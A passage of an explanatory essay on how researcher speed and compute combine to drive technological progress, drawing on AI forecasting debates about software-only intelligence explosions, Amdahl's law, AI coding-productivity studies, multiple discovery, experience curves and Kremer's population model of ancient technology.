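# Would slower or weaker researchers slow technological progress? How labour and compute combine in research

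## The question and the terms it needs

Technological progress needs people who think of things to try and equipment to try them with. Would it slow down if the people thought more slowly or were less able? The answer depends on how much of the pace comes from the researchers and how much from experiments, machines and computing power. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) care about this because AI systems may come to do the research that improves AI many times faster than humans do. How much that would speed up progress depends on how much the speed of researchers matters.

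The question came up in an exchange in April 2025. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of roughly 20 years until AI can do every job that people do remotely, over a computer. Many shorter forecasts rely on a "software-only singularity", a loop in which AI systems improve AI software, creating more and better AI researchers who improve the software further, without many more chips. Erdil doubted this would happen, arguing that research on AI software needs data and experimental compute (computing power for trying out ideas) as well as thought. If the amount of thinking grew by many orders of magnitude while data and experimental compute stayed about the same, he expected their shortage to stop the acceleration.

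Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied with a thought experiment about a civilization whose smartest member is only as smart as today's median person and whose brains all run 50 times slower than ours. He thought that it would make technological progress much more slowly. Conversely, he thought that AIs as far above the smartest human as the smartest human is above the median should make many sectors go much faster if they ran 50 times faster than people and in hundreds of thousands of copies. (Two hundred thousand copies at that speed would work as many hours as 10 million people, not counting their greater ability.) He guessed that Erdil would reject the first claim and say that slowing everyone down makes no big difference, which Greenblatt found surprising. He added that Erdil might instead think that having many workers is nearly as good as having fast ones, and expect some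 other input to run short.

Another participant doubted that Erdil would deny that human speed affects the rate of progress. If it did not, "literal calendar time" seemed the only alternative, and the participant could not see how calendar time would affect the rate. Greenblatt answered that physical bottlenecks and compute shortages could make it matter.

The respondent read Erdil more accurately. Erdil's claim is about progress in AI software while the supply of chips stays roughly constant, and he doesn't claim that slower humans would leave progress unchanged. He holds his view loosely, calling his own arguments "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, within the following decade, progress in AI methods runs ten times faster for at least a few months while the world's stock of compute no more than doubles. He thinks such a software-only singularity is about as likely as not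 if his arguments fail, so the 10% implies roughly a one-in-five chance that they do. One of his arguments is that the important software innovations appear to need experimental compute to discover and to work only in large models, which would make them hard to find through thought and small experiments alone.

Erdil's view of the economy as a whole is very different: he finds an explosive acceleration quite plausible once AI has automated much of the economy, so that compute and data grow alongside research labour. Someone who thinks more labour speeds progress when the other inputs keep up presumably also thinks less labour slows it.

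Speed plays a small part in the essay because Erdil did not expect the first AI systems capable of all remote work to be much faster than humans at most of it. He estimated that computers are faster than people by a factor of perhaps billions at arithmetic, about 1,000 at translation, and less than 10 at longer tasks such as searching for material and writing a report, as OpenAI's Deep Research does. Greenblatt replied that buyers could already pay extra to run AI models more than ten times faster. If speed is worth a lot in research, companies will buy it there well before AI can do every remote job.

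### The older argument about chips

Forecasters have reasoned in this way for forty years, often about computer hardware. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from a cost of computing that halved about every four years, and supposed that the rate of improvement is proportional to the size of the community of computer scientists. Build as many artificial computer scientists as there are human ones, and the halving time falls to two years. He put this into two equations. Let c be the size of the community (1 for the human one at the start), x the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then

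dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

where A = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173 per year, the value at which a community of constant size doubles x every four years. More researchers make computing cheaper, cheaper computing buys more researchers, and for any positive R the community reaches infinite size at a finite date. If spending at the starting price would add a tenth of the human community each year, that date is about 11 years off. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down on the way there, and settled for at least a hundredfold growth in those 11 years.

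The equations have no term for laboratories, test equipment or factories, so by assumption a community half the size improves computing at half the rate. In an afterthought, Solomonoff dropped the idea that output grows in proportion to the number of researchers. He thought a single machine with n times the capacity would do far more than n times the science, because its parts would share knowledge much better than separate people can.

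Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, moved the argument from the number of researchers to their speed. His example was Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months or so. He recalls asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart of it continued unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer would have a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence was what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards. The pace of doubling should be "a function of the engineers", not of how often the Earth goes round the Sun, so faster engineers should produce a faster Moore's law.

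Yudkowsky gave a deliberately naive calculation in which researchers working at constant speed double the speed of computers every 18 months, and the researchers themselves run on those computers. After the first doubling, the next takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5, so all the doublings together take 36 months. Yudkowsky believed the direction of this result but not the number. In his extreme case, minds a million times faster than ours would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and it is hard to believe that they would still need 18 months for their next generation of hardware.

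Yudkowsky accepted that instruments and machinery might have to speed up too. By 2013 he had also stopped expecting Moore's law to play much of a role in AI self-improvement, partly because he expected better algorithms to matter more and partly because chip factories take so long to build. This didn't change his view of what drives Moore's law.

A critic can also object that engineers never worked at a constant speed in the relevant sense, because they used each generation of computers to design the next. The historical trend therefore already includes the feedback from faster chips to faster design, and extrapolating it gives no reason to expect progress to rise above the trend. This is a fair objection to the 36-month sum. But human brains stayed at about the same speed while the tools improved, so the trend alone doesn't show what a change in brain speed would do.

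### Who slows down, in what way, and for how long

Everyone in Greenblatt's civilization is slower, including the farmers, the chip engineers and the officials who approve power stations. At a fiftieth of present speed, an eight-hour working day contains less than ten minutes of thinking at today's rate, and a forty-year career contains less than ten months. It would be very surprising if that society made each invention on the same date we did. Slowing only the people who do AI research is a far milder change and much closer to what Erdil was writing about.

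The thought experiment also lowers two qualities of the researchers together:

- Serial speed is how much thinking and work one researcher gets through in an hour of calendar time.
- Ability is how good a researcher is at choosing, designing and interpreting work, apart from speed.

A slow researcher of normal ability gets to the same result later, while a less able one may never get there. Yudkowsky suggests that some people probably could not understand linear algebra even if they lived for ever and could work through a simulation of a great mathematician by hand. So someone who agrees that Greenblatt's civilization would stagnate may be reacting to the lack of ability and have no firm view about speed.

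Having fewer researchers is different from having slower or weaker ones. Parallel labour is the number of researchers working at the same time, which Solomonoff varied in his equations. Fifty people working at a fiftieth of normal speed do as much total work as one person at normal speed, but the one person will be first to finish a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

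The respondent in the 2025 exchange pointed out that a general slowdown would reduce the supply of compute within a couple of years, because the engineers at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML would also become slower and less effective. Nvidia designs AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds the machines that print their circuits. Anyone who thinks that compute sets the pace therefore still has to explain where the compute comes from. To isolate the part that AI researchers play, we have to assume that the supply of compute follows the path it would have followed anyway. "Fixed compute" can refer to that path, which may be rising, or to a stock of chips that stays at today's level, which is a much harsher condition.

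The effect of a slowdown also depends on when it is measured. A year after AI researchers slowed down, their companies would still have the chips in their data centres and the ideas already in print. If progress ran at half its normal rate, the field would be six months behind after one year and ten years behind after twenty. Under a general slowdown the gap could widen faster, because researchers in the twentieth year would also lack the tools that others would otherwise have invented by the tenth.

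The narrowest version of the question is probably the most useful for the dispute about AI. In this version, only AI researchers slow down, their ability and number stay the same, compute grows as usual, and progress is assessed after a few years. Greenblatt's original version is more vivid, but people with almost any view of research could answer "yes" to it.

### Terms from economics and computing

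A bakery that sells bread and also tries out new recipes has most of the features that matter here.

The bakery's ovens correspond to compute, or computing power. Engineers measure compute in operations (single arithmetical steps) or in chip-hours, much as a baker might count oven-hours. An AI company uses compute to train its final models, serve users and try out research ideas. Experimental compute is only the part used to try out research ideas. Compute used for one purpose is unavailable for the others, just as a test loaf takes up oven space that could hold a loaf for sale.

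Algorithmic progress in AI is an improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. Similarly, a baker might develop a new dough that bakes as well in 30 minutes as the old one did in 40, so the shop gets the same bread from a quarter less oven time. Algorithmic progress may itself need compute, just as the baker could think of the new dough without an oven but had to bake a test loaf to find out whether it worked.

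Elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input. If the bakers in a shop work 10% more hours and the shop makes 4% more bread, the elasticity of bread with respect to bakers' hours is about 0.4. An elasticity describes modest changes around the present situation. Applying 0.4 to a fifty-fold cut in hours gives about a fifth of the bread (50 to the power −0.4 is 0.21), but a shop with a fiftieth of its staff time might not open at all. The same caution applies when someone uses an estimate of how research responds to labour to judge a civilization that thinks 50 times slower.

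Bakers and ovens are complements, because a bakery needs both and neither can readily do the other's job. Gas and electric ovens are substitutes, because a bakery can use more of one and fewer of the other with little effect. Most pairs of inputs lie between these cases. Economists measure how readily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is below 1 for complements and above 1 for substitutes. Their standard formulas for research output combine labour, compute and equipment into one quantity, research effort, using an exponent determined by σ.

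A bottleneck is an input so scarce that adding more of the other inputs raises output only a little. If a bakery's only oven is always full, hiring another baker will add little bread. If the bakery buys two more ovens, it may then have too few bakers. Whether an input is a bottleneck therefore depends on how much there is of the others, and a plentiful input can become the scarce one if the amounts change enough.

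### Three answers

The speed at which people think may drive technological progress. Equipment is a product of earlier thinking, so a society that thought at half speed would get both its ideas and its instruments later. In Solomonoff's equations, progress depends only on researchers, though he measured their number and not their speed.

Inputs other than labour may instead limit the pace of research. Experiments take time to run however fast researchers work, machines are scarce, and researchers already spend part of their time waiting for both. Somewhat slower researchers would then wait less and produce nearly as much, at least until the slowdown affected the people who build the machines.

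Labour and compute may also both matter, as complements, so that slowing researchers hurts more than speeding them up helps. Researchers fifty times slower would leave machines idle for lack of ideas to test, while researchers fifty times faster would have more ideas than the machines could test. In that case, Greenblatt could be right about the slow civilization and Erdil about the fast AI researchers. Greenblatt's side would then ask why research today should happen to be so close to the point where extra speed stops helping. Greenblatt and Lifland press this point in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, using invented companies whose staff have less time than those of real companies.

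## Human time and waiting time in a research project

How much a researcher's speed matters depends first on how much of a project is waiting. Suppose a researcher at an AI company suspects that a language model would learn faster if it were trained on the easy texts first. She picks this idea over several others and designs an experiment, choosing how large a model to train, what to compare it with and how big an improvement would count. She writes and debugs the code, then sends the job to a cluster of chips and waits while they train the model. When the run ends, she checks that any improvement isn't due to chance or error, and decides whether to try the idea on a larger model.

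With invented figures, the ten days might go like this:

| Step | Days | Whose clock |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 1 | Researcher |
| Designing the experiment | 1 | Researcher |
| Writing and debugging the code | 2.5 | Researcher |
| Waiting for the run | 4 | Chips |
| Reading the result | 1 | Researcher |
| Deciding what to do next | 0.5 | Researcher |

Human time and waiting time are harder to separate in practice. Debugging includes short test runs, and some of the waiting is for a colleague's approval, which would come later if colleagues were slower too. Only time that doesn't depend on how fast people think should count as compute time.

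### The formula

Let H be the human time in a project, W the waiting time, and s the researcher's speed compared with today's. Then

project time = H/s + W

The project above has 6 days of human time and 4 of waiting. If the researcher is 50 times slower, it takes 300 + 4 = 304 days, about 30 times as long. If she is 50 times faster, it takes 0.12 + 4 = 4.12 days, so the project finishes only 2.4 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast researcher would still have to wait 4 days, so the project can't finish more than 2.5 times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

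Slowing a researcher down has a larger effect than speeding them up, because a slowdown can add any number of days to the human part of the project, while a speed-up can remove at most the six days it now takes. The difference is slight for small changes, since a researcher who is 10% faster saves about 0.55 days and one who is 10% slower loses about 0.67. It is very large at a factor of 50, and it remains even if the assumed shares of human and waiting time change a lot.

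| Human share of the project | Researchers 50 times slower | Researchers 50 times faster | Ceiling on the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 times as long | 8.5 times as fast | 10 |
| 60% | 30 times as long | 2.4 times as fast | 2.5 |
| 10% | 5.9 times as long | 1.1 times as fast | 1.1 |

If human work became fifty times slower, a project would take less than twice as long only if that work made up about 2% or less of its original length. It is hard to think of much research like that, and much easier to imagine a project that would barely be shortened if human work became fifty times faster.

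The formula gives the length of one project. It doesn't directly give the number of projects a laboratory finishes in a year, because most researchers have other work to do during a run. If all the researchers became 50 times faster and the company bought no more chips, they would submit far more jobs and the queue for the cluster would grow. W would then rise, and they would gain even less than the formula implies.

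### How long training runs take

Four days is short compared with the largest training runs. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) puts the main training phase of the most powerful systems at several months. Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Large runs from the generation of Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024, often took up to 90 days. At that growth rate, the figure would reach about six months in 2026, though this is an extrapolation.

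Epoch AI also argues that runs longer than about nine months don't pay, and expects the trend to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. The argument is about when to start. A company that wants the best model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and a bigger budget. Suppose that the computing power it can use grows at a continuous rate g, and that whatever it has at the start is what it uses throughout. A run of length L then delivers compute in proportion to

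L · e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. In an older calculation Epoch AI put g at about 1.31 a year, a little under a fourfold increase annually, which makes the best length 0.76 years. If budgets stood still and only the chips improved, g would be about 0.28 and the best length more than three and a half years.

Even the length of a training run, the longest wait in AI research, depends partly on how fast everything else is moving. Eth and Davidson describe run length as a compromise. They expect companies to choose much shorter runs if progress became very fast, because a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished. Suppose better methods made training 30 times more efficient. A company could finish its next run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a bigger model. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes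 three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. If each takes nine-tenths as long, they would fit into twenty months. In both cases the company gives up some capability to save time, and nobody knows whether progress could continue that way.

Most experiments don't wait for a run of this size. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes the final run as the last step of a long process that includes running experiments at various scales, producing synthetic data and training models that the company never releases. More work follows the final run, and Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass before a company announces the model. Replacing the chips takes even longer.

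### Researchers can change the steps

The weakest part of the formula is its assumption that researchers would follow the same steps at any speed. A researcher with 50 times as long to think before each run would surely spend some of that time finding ways to use the cluster less.

Eth and Davidson list several ways that AI systems could do this if they supplied abundant research labour. The systems could find bugs and design flaws before launching a run, choose more carefully which ideas to test, watch every run and stop it once the answer is clear, and learn more from each result. They could also run smaller experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Or they could move to work that needs little compute, such as improving prompts, briefly training an existing model further, and writing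 software that lets a model use tools.

If ten times as much thought beforehand would halve the run in the ten-day project, an ordinary researcher would have to work for 60 days to shorten the run by two, which would not be worthwhile. A researcher 50 times as fast would do the same work in 1.2 days. With a two-day run, the project would then take 3.2 days, making it 3.1 times as fast as the original and exceeding the supposed ceiling of 2.5.

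Slow researchers can adapt too, by running more tests to save thinking time. At a fiftieth of normal speed, choosing carefully what to test takes very long. Suppose the researcher halves her 300 days by testing many variants instead of choosing between them, and the runs now take 20 days. The project then takes 170 days, which is 17 times as long as before instead of 30. So the formula with fixed steps overstates the harm of a slowdown as well as understating the benefit of a speed-up.

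How far this goes is uncertain. If Erdil is right that the important ideas work only in large models, small runs can't show whether those ideas work, however careful researchers are. Eth and Davidson add that even with workarounds, progress could be slower than if none were needed, and they call the question open. Even so, researchers save their own time today because it is scarce, and would save something else if it became plentiful.

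### Do the machines run all night?

One participant in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's argument proposed a quick test of whether people limit the pace of research. The test is whether the equipment stops when researchers go home or keeps running through the night while they wait for it. A laboratory that works from nine to five could go at least three times as fast if its staff never had to eat or sleep.

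Several people replied that their laboratories did run all night. One recalled spending three months designing and building an experiment, then almost a year collecting data round the clock. Designing and building it instantly would have shortened the project by only about a fifth, unless the researchers had also found a faster way to collect the data. Another person used to start a program in the afternoon and read its output the next morning.

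The test is useful but easy to misread. A laptop that sits idle between keystrokes for most of the day may still be essential to the work, so idle machines don't show that machines contribute little. Busy machines are even less informative, because a company that has spent billions on chips will keep them running whether or not the experiments are any good, and more capable researchers might learn more from the same hours of computing. It also helps to check how long finished results go unread. Faster readers would speed up the work if results sit for days, but they wouldn't help much if researchers already open each one within minutes and have no other work to do.

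### When only the coding gets faster

Nobody has made a researcher 50 times faster, but AI tools have greatly sped up one step of software work, writing code. Two studies examined what happened to the later steps.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, batches of changes that a programmer submits for checking before they enter the product. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The estimates used the 564 developers who had been active in at least three months. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for company-wide trends.

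Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, a 2.09-fold increase. The main estimate of AI's contribution is smaller, a 1.46-fold increase, and is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it didn't limit spending on AI tools, and they treat their figures as closer to an upper bound than to an average.

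The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance. The company dealt with the backlog mainly by having people review fewer pull requests and AI review more. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share checked by an AI reviewer rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

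At first, slow reviewing limited the gains from faster coding, which seems to fit Amdahl's law. Within months the company found a way to do less reviewing, which seems to fit the objection to that law. It is unclear whether the company lost anything by reviewing less. Programmers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, but that measure misses faults that take a long time to appear.

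In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether the extra code became finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because current non-users might be using AI without leaving a public trace. Three generations of tools together increased commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, projects by 50% and releases (versions packaged for users) by only 30%.

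People also tend to adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while commits rose about 23% after developers adopted Docker, which packages software. Supervised AI agents had raised commits by 109%, so a burst of activity around adoption can't explain most of that gain. It could explain a larger share of the effect on releases, which is small and builds up gradually.

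To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues fitted a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Using data on the oldest tool, which only completes lines of code, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which makes the two inputs strong complements. Under their fitted values, if human effort stays fixed, unlimited output at one stage would raise output at the next by only about 59%, while cutting the first stage's output to a fiftieth would reduce the next stage's output about 45-fold. The project-time formula has the same asymmetry between speedups and slowdowns, though the data here contain no slowdowns and Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylized. Newer tools did better than the model predicted at several later stages, apparently because they help with those stages directly.

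In both studies, the slow steps were largely other people's work. If everyone thought faster, the reviewers would speed up along with the programmers, so the studies are a poor guide to that case. They are a better guide to what happens when AI speeds up only some tasks. They are also a reason for caution when AI companies base claims of faster research on the amount of code written.

Some of the limits were outside software development. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps in the three months after release didn't increase. Demirer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the additional apps were poor or people had no time to find and try them.

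## Does technology advance with the calendar or with the people working on it?

A year of round-the-clock data collection takes a year however fast the scientists think, so the pace of a project that needs it depends partly on the calendar. A much bolder view is that whole technologies advance on a schedule, with each invention arriving at a set time whoever is working on it. If that were true, slower or weaker researchers might slow progress very little.

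The view that technology advances with the calendar is less odd than it sounds, because many technologies improve very steadily. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the costs of 53 technologies as falling at a constant percentage rate, different for each technology, with random shocks. The model described its own forecasting errors well enough that very different technologies fitted a single error distribution. The trends mostly continue over decades, even as the people working on each technology change.

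### Several inventors at once

Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent for the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Brian Potter gives more examples of multiple invention in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*: Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented incandescent bulbs in 1880, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of some 150 cases of independent discovery. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, credits the list with establishing among sociologists the idea that discoveries become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are looking. Merton had made a stronger claim in 1961, quoted in *Classics in Historiography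 of Science*, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples".

These cases are good evidence that the world didn't need Bell in particular, but they don't show that everyone in the field could have been slower without delaying progress. Bell and Gray both thought at ordinary human speed, and so did the people whose work they drew on. If everyone had thought at half speed for the previous century, the two men might still have filed close together, but decades later.

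Suppose 20 researchers work separately on a problem, and each would take 20 years on average to solve it, with the same chance of success at every moment. The average wait for the first solution is one year. If one researcher leaves, the wait rises by only about 19 days, but if all 20 work at half speed, it doubles to two years. The slower field would still have plenty of near-simultaneous discoveries, since the second solution would follow the first by about two years on average instead of one.

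Merton recognized that historians know which scientists made a discovery but usually don't know how many others tried and failed. So nobody can say how many scientists, of what ability, are needed to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton warned that if funders avoided "duplication" by supporting only one or very few projects on each problem, a discovery might stop being inevitable, at least for a while. He also thought that a genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, so in his theory a field without geniuses would need more people to make the same discoveries.

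Lists of famous cases also can't show how common simultaneous discovery is, because nobody compiles the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, that implies a risk of about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every finished protein model in one database, more than one team had worked on the same or a closely related protein in 2.9% of cases. The rate for US patents is much lower. Even if every formal dispute over who invented something first was a true case of simultaneous invention, such cases made up about 0.02% of successful applications.

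Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance of someone else publishing it is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is between 54% and 67%. This calculation is rough because the yearly chance may rise as a field develops, and Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important. For ordinary ideas, though, losing even one researcher may delay the result by decades.

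Wars provide a harder test of the idea that discoveries arrive on a schedule. If they did, two groups of scientists who stopped communicating should have kept making the same ones. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, during which the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%. The titles of papers from the two sides became less alike with each year of the war. Soviet and American mathematics also grew apart during the Cold War. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem that none of the Americans he asked could solve, and it turned out that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that kind. It is unclear how much the Americans had missed overall, since the number of papers they wrote and the citations those papers received didn't change much once contact resumed.

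### Inventions that had to wait

A better argument that technology advances with the calendar is that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Kelly (2010) quotes a passage in which Ogburn and Thomas named six men who claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway, and asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. Engineers in 1700, however brilliant or numerous, couldn't have built one without making those inventions first.

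Recent inventions have usually come soon after the last thing they needed became available. The blog (Roughly) Daily reposted an analysis of major inventions up to 1970 that compares when each was made with when it would have become straightforward to make. Of the 60 inventions made after 1900, three-quarters came within ten years of that date and all came within fifty. Of the 30 inventions on the whole list that came more than a century late, 29 date from before 1900. The date when an invention became straightforward is a judgment made in hindsight, so the exact gaps are somewhat uncertain.

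The short gaps between when a modern invention became possible and when someone made it suggest that inventors were often waiting for a missing piece. But that piece was usually an invention too, so it would have arrived later if people had worked more slowly. The long gaps before 1900 are also evidence against the idea that technology advances on a fixed schedule, because all the pieces were available for a hundred years before anyone put them together. The gaps plausibly shrank because many more people were looking for inventions.

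### Cost by date and cost by output

Economists and engineers have a statistical version of this dispute, about whether the date or the amount produced better predicts a product's cost. Moore's law, originally a claim about chips, says in its general form that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law is named after Theodore Wright, who proposed in 1936 that the cost of making an aeroplane falls by a constant percentage each time the total number built so far doubles. Economists call that total "experience", because the usual explanation is that people learn by making things.

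Let c be the cost of one unit, t the time in years and x the number of units made so far. Then

Moore: c = c₀ · e^(−mt)

Wright: c = k · x^(−w)

where m and w say how fast cost falls, and c₀ and k are constants. These look like very different theories. Under the first, a factory could close for ten years and reopen with lower costs. Under the second, its costs would be the same as on the day it closed.

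In practice it is very hard to tell them apart, because production tends to grow exponentially. Suppose x = x₀ · e^(gt). Then

t = ln(x/x₀) / g

c = c₀ · e^(−mt) = c₀ · (x/x₀)^(−m/g)

The last expression is Wright's law with w = m/g. So if production grows exponentially and cost follows either Moore's law or Wright's law exactly, it will also follow the other exactly.

For example, suppose that costs halve every four years while cumulative production doubles every two. An analyst could describe this with Moore's law, as a 16% fall in cost each year, or with Wright's law, as a 29% fall with each doubling of cumulative production. Both descriptions fit the data perfectly, and their forecasts differ only if production departs from this exponential trend. If yearly output stayed flat from now on, the cost in 20 years would be about 3% of today's under Moore's law and about 36% under Wright's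 law.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these laws and several others on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with yearly records covering 10 to 39 years. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each law to the data up to some past date and checking its forecasts against later data. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was close behind because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. The measured w was also close to m/g, as the derivation predicts.

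*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains that uneven production helps less than one would expect in separating the two laws, because experience is a running total. One bad year barely changes that total, so experience follows a smooth curve even when yearly output doesn't. Nagy and colleagues concluded that a proper test needs technologies whose production did not grow exponentially, and their database had too few of them.

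### A test from the Second World War

American arms production had the pattern the test needed. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and output of many weapons then levelled off or fell as military needs changed. Ford began making one model of armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling more or less throughout.

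War also makes it less likely that falling costs caused production to rise, rather than the other way around. In peacetime, cheaper products sell better, but in wartime the government bought what the armed forces needed and put speed of delivery ahead of price.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, gathered three sets of American wartime data. One has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, mostly for aircraft. Another has an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, and the last has price indices for contracts with branches of the War Department. The main calculation relates the change in cost to the change in experience:

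change in log cost = −a − b · (change in log experience)

Here b is the effect of experience, and a is the amount by which cost falls each month even if experience stays the same. In the labour data, experience grew by about 20% a month and b was about 0.22, so experience accounts for roughly 4.4 percentage points of the average monthly fall of 6.6%. The time trend, a, accounts for the other 2.2 points.

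| Data | Average monthly fall | Share for time | Share for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 6.6% | 33% | 67% |
| Unit costs of products | 0.8% | 60% | 40% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 54% | 46% |

The last column shows what the time trend does not account for. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that time and experience both mattered, "in roughly similar proportions".

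The labour result is the most solid. When Lafond and colleagues let each series have its own time trend, the effect of experience stayed the same in the labour data but disappeared in the contract prices, though the contract-price estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original figure. The shares also depend on how much of each product factories had made before the war, which they had to estimate. No plausible estimate raised the share for time above about 70%. So even at the upper end, a good part of the improvement came from production experience and would not have happened if the factories had waited.

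### What the time trend contains

A time trend in a regression picks up everything that changed steadily and that nobody measured, so the other half shouldn't be attributed to the passage of time itself. For wartime factories, the unmeasured changes could include better machine tools, cheaper materials, methods borrowed from other industries and research in laboratories elsewhere. Lafond and colleagues could not find monthly research figures for each product, so they can't separate the effect of research from the rest.

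Growth in research can look like an effect of time. Suppose cost depends only on the accumulated stock of research, R, according to c = c₀ · R^(−k), and R starts at 1 and grows at a steady rate r. Then c = c₀ · e^(−krt), which is Moore's law with m = kr. An analyst without data on R would find that cost fell at a constant rate over time, even though the entire fall came from research. If R grew half as fast, m would halve too. The original Moore's law may well be an example, since the chip industry greatly increased its research effort while the trend continued.

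There is some evidence that time trends stand in for other things. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of manufacturing plants by Bahk and Gort in which the effect of calendar time disappeared or even reversed once the analysis accounted for the age of the plants' machinery. In a study of renewable energy, Söderholm and Sundqvist found that the time trend tended to absorb the effect of research spending.

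The trends themselves also fit badly with the idea that progress depends only on the passing of time. Computer chips improve far faster than beer, perhaps because some technologies are easier to improve or because more people work on them. Either way, something other than time has to set the rate. Nagy and colleagues also note that information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, which a fixed yearly rate can't produce.

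Experience, counted in aeroplanes built, is also an imperfect measure of human effort. A factory might build the same number with workers and engineers who learned half as much from each one. Even if Wright's law were exactly right, we would still need to find out how much of the learning depends on the speed and ability of the people doing it.

### Populations cut off by the sea

A direct test of whether technology advances with the calendar would compare groups of different sizes over the same length of time. The end of the last ice age created roughly these conditions. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded land bridges, almost ending contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, compared these regions as of around 1500, when Columbus's voyages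 had just begun to reconnect them.

Kremer's model starts from the assumption that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. An invention costs no more to make when more people use it, so technology grows in proportion to the number of people:

growth rate of technology = g · p

where p is population and g is research productivity per person. He also assumes that, for most of history, populations grew until they reached the limit that their technology could feed. Population growth should then have sped up as the population rose, and it did. Growth was below 0.00073% a year in the long period before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Steady progress by the calendar would have given a constant rate.

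Those figures could also fit a timetable that speeds up by itself, but the separated regions help tell the two explanations apart. If technology followed any single timetable, all the regions should have reached about the same level by 1500, whereas if it depended on people, the larger regions should have been ahead because they started with more people.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 (million) | People per km² |
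|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

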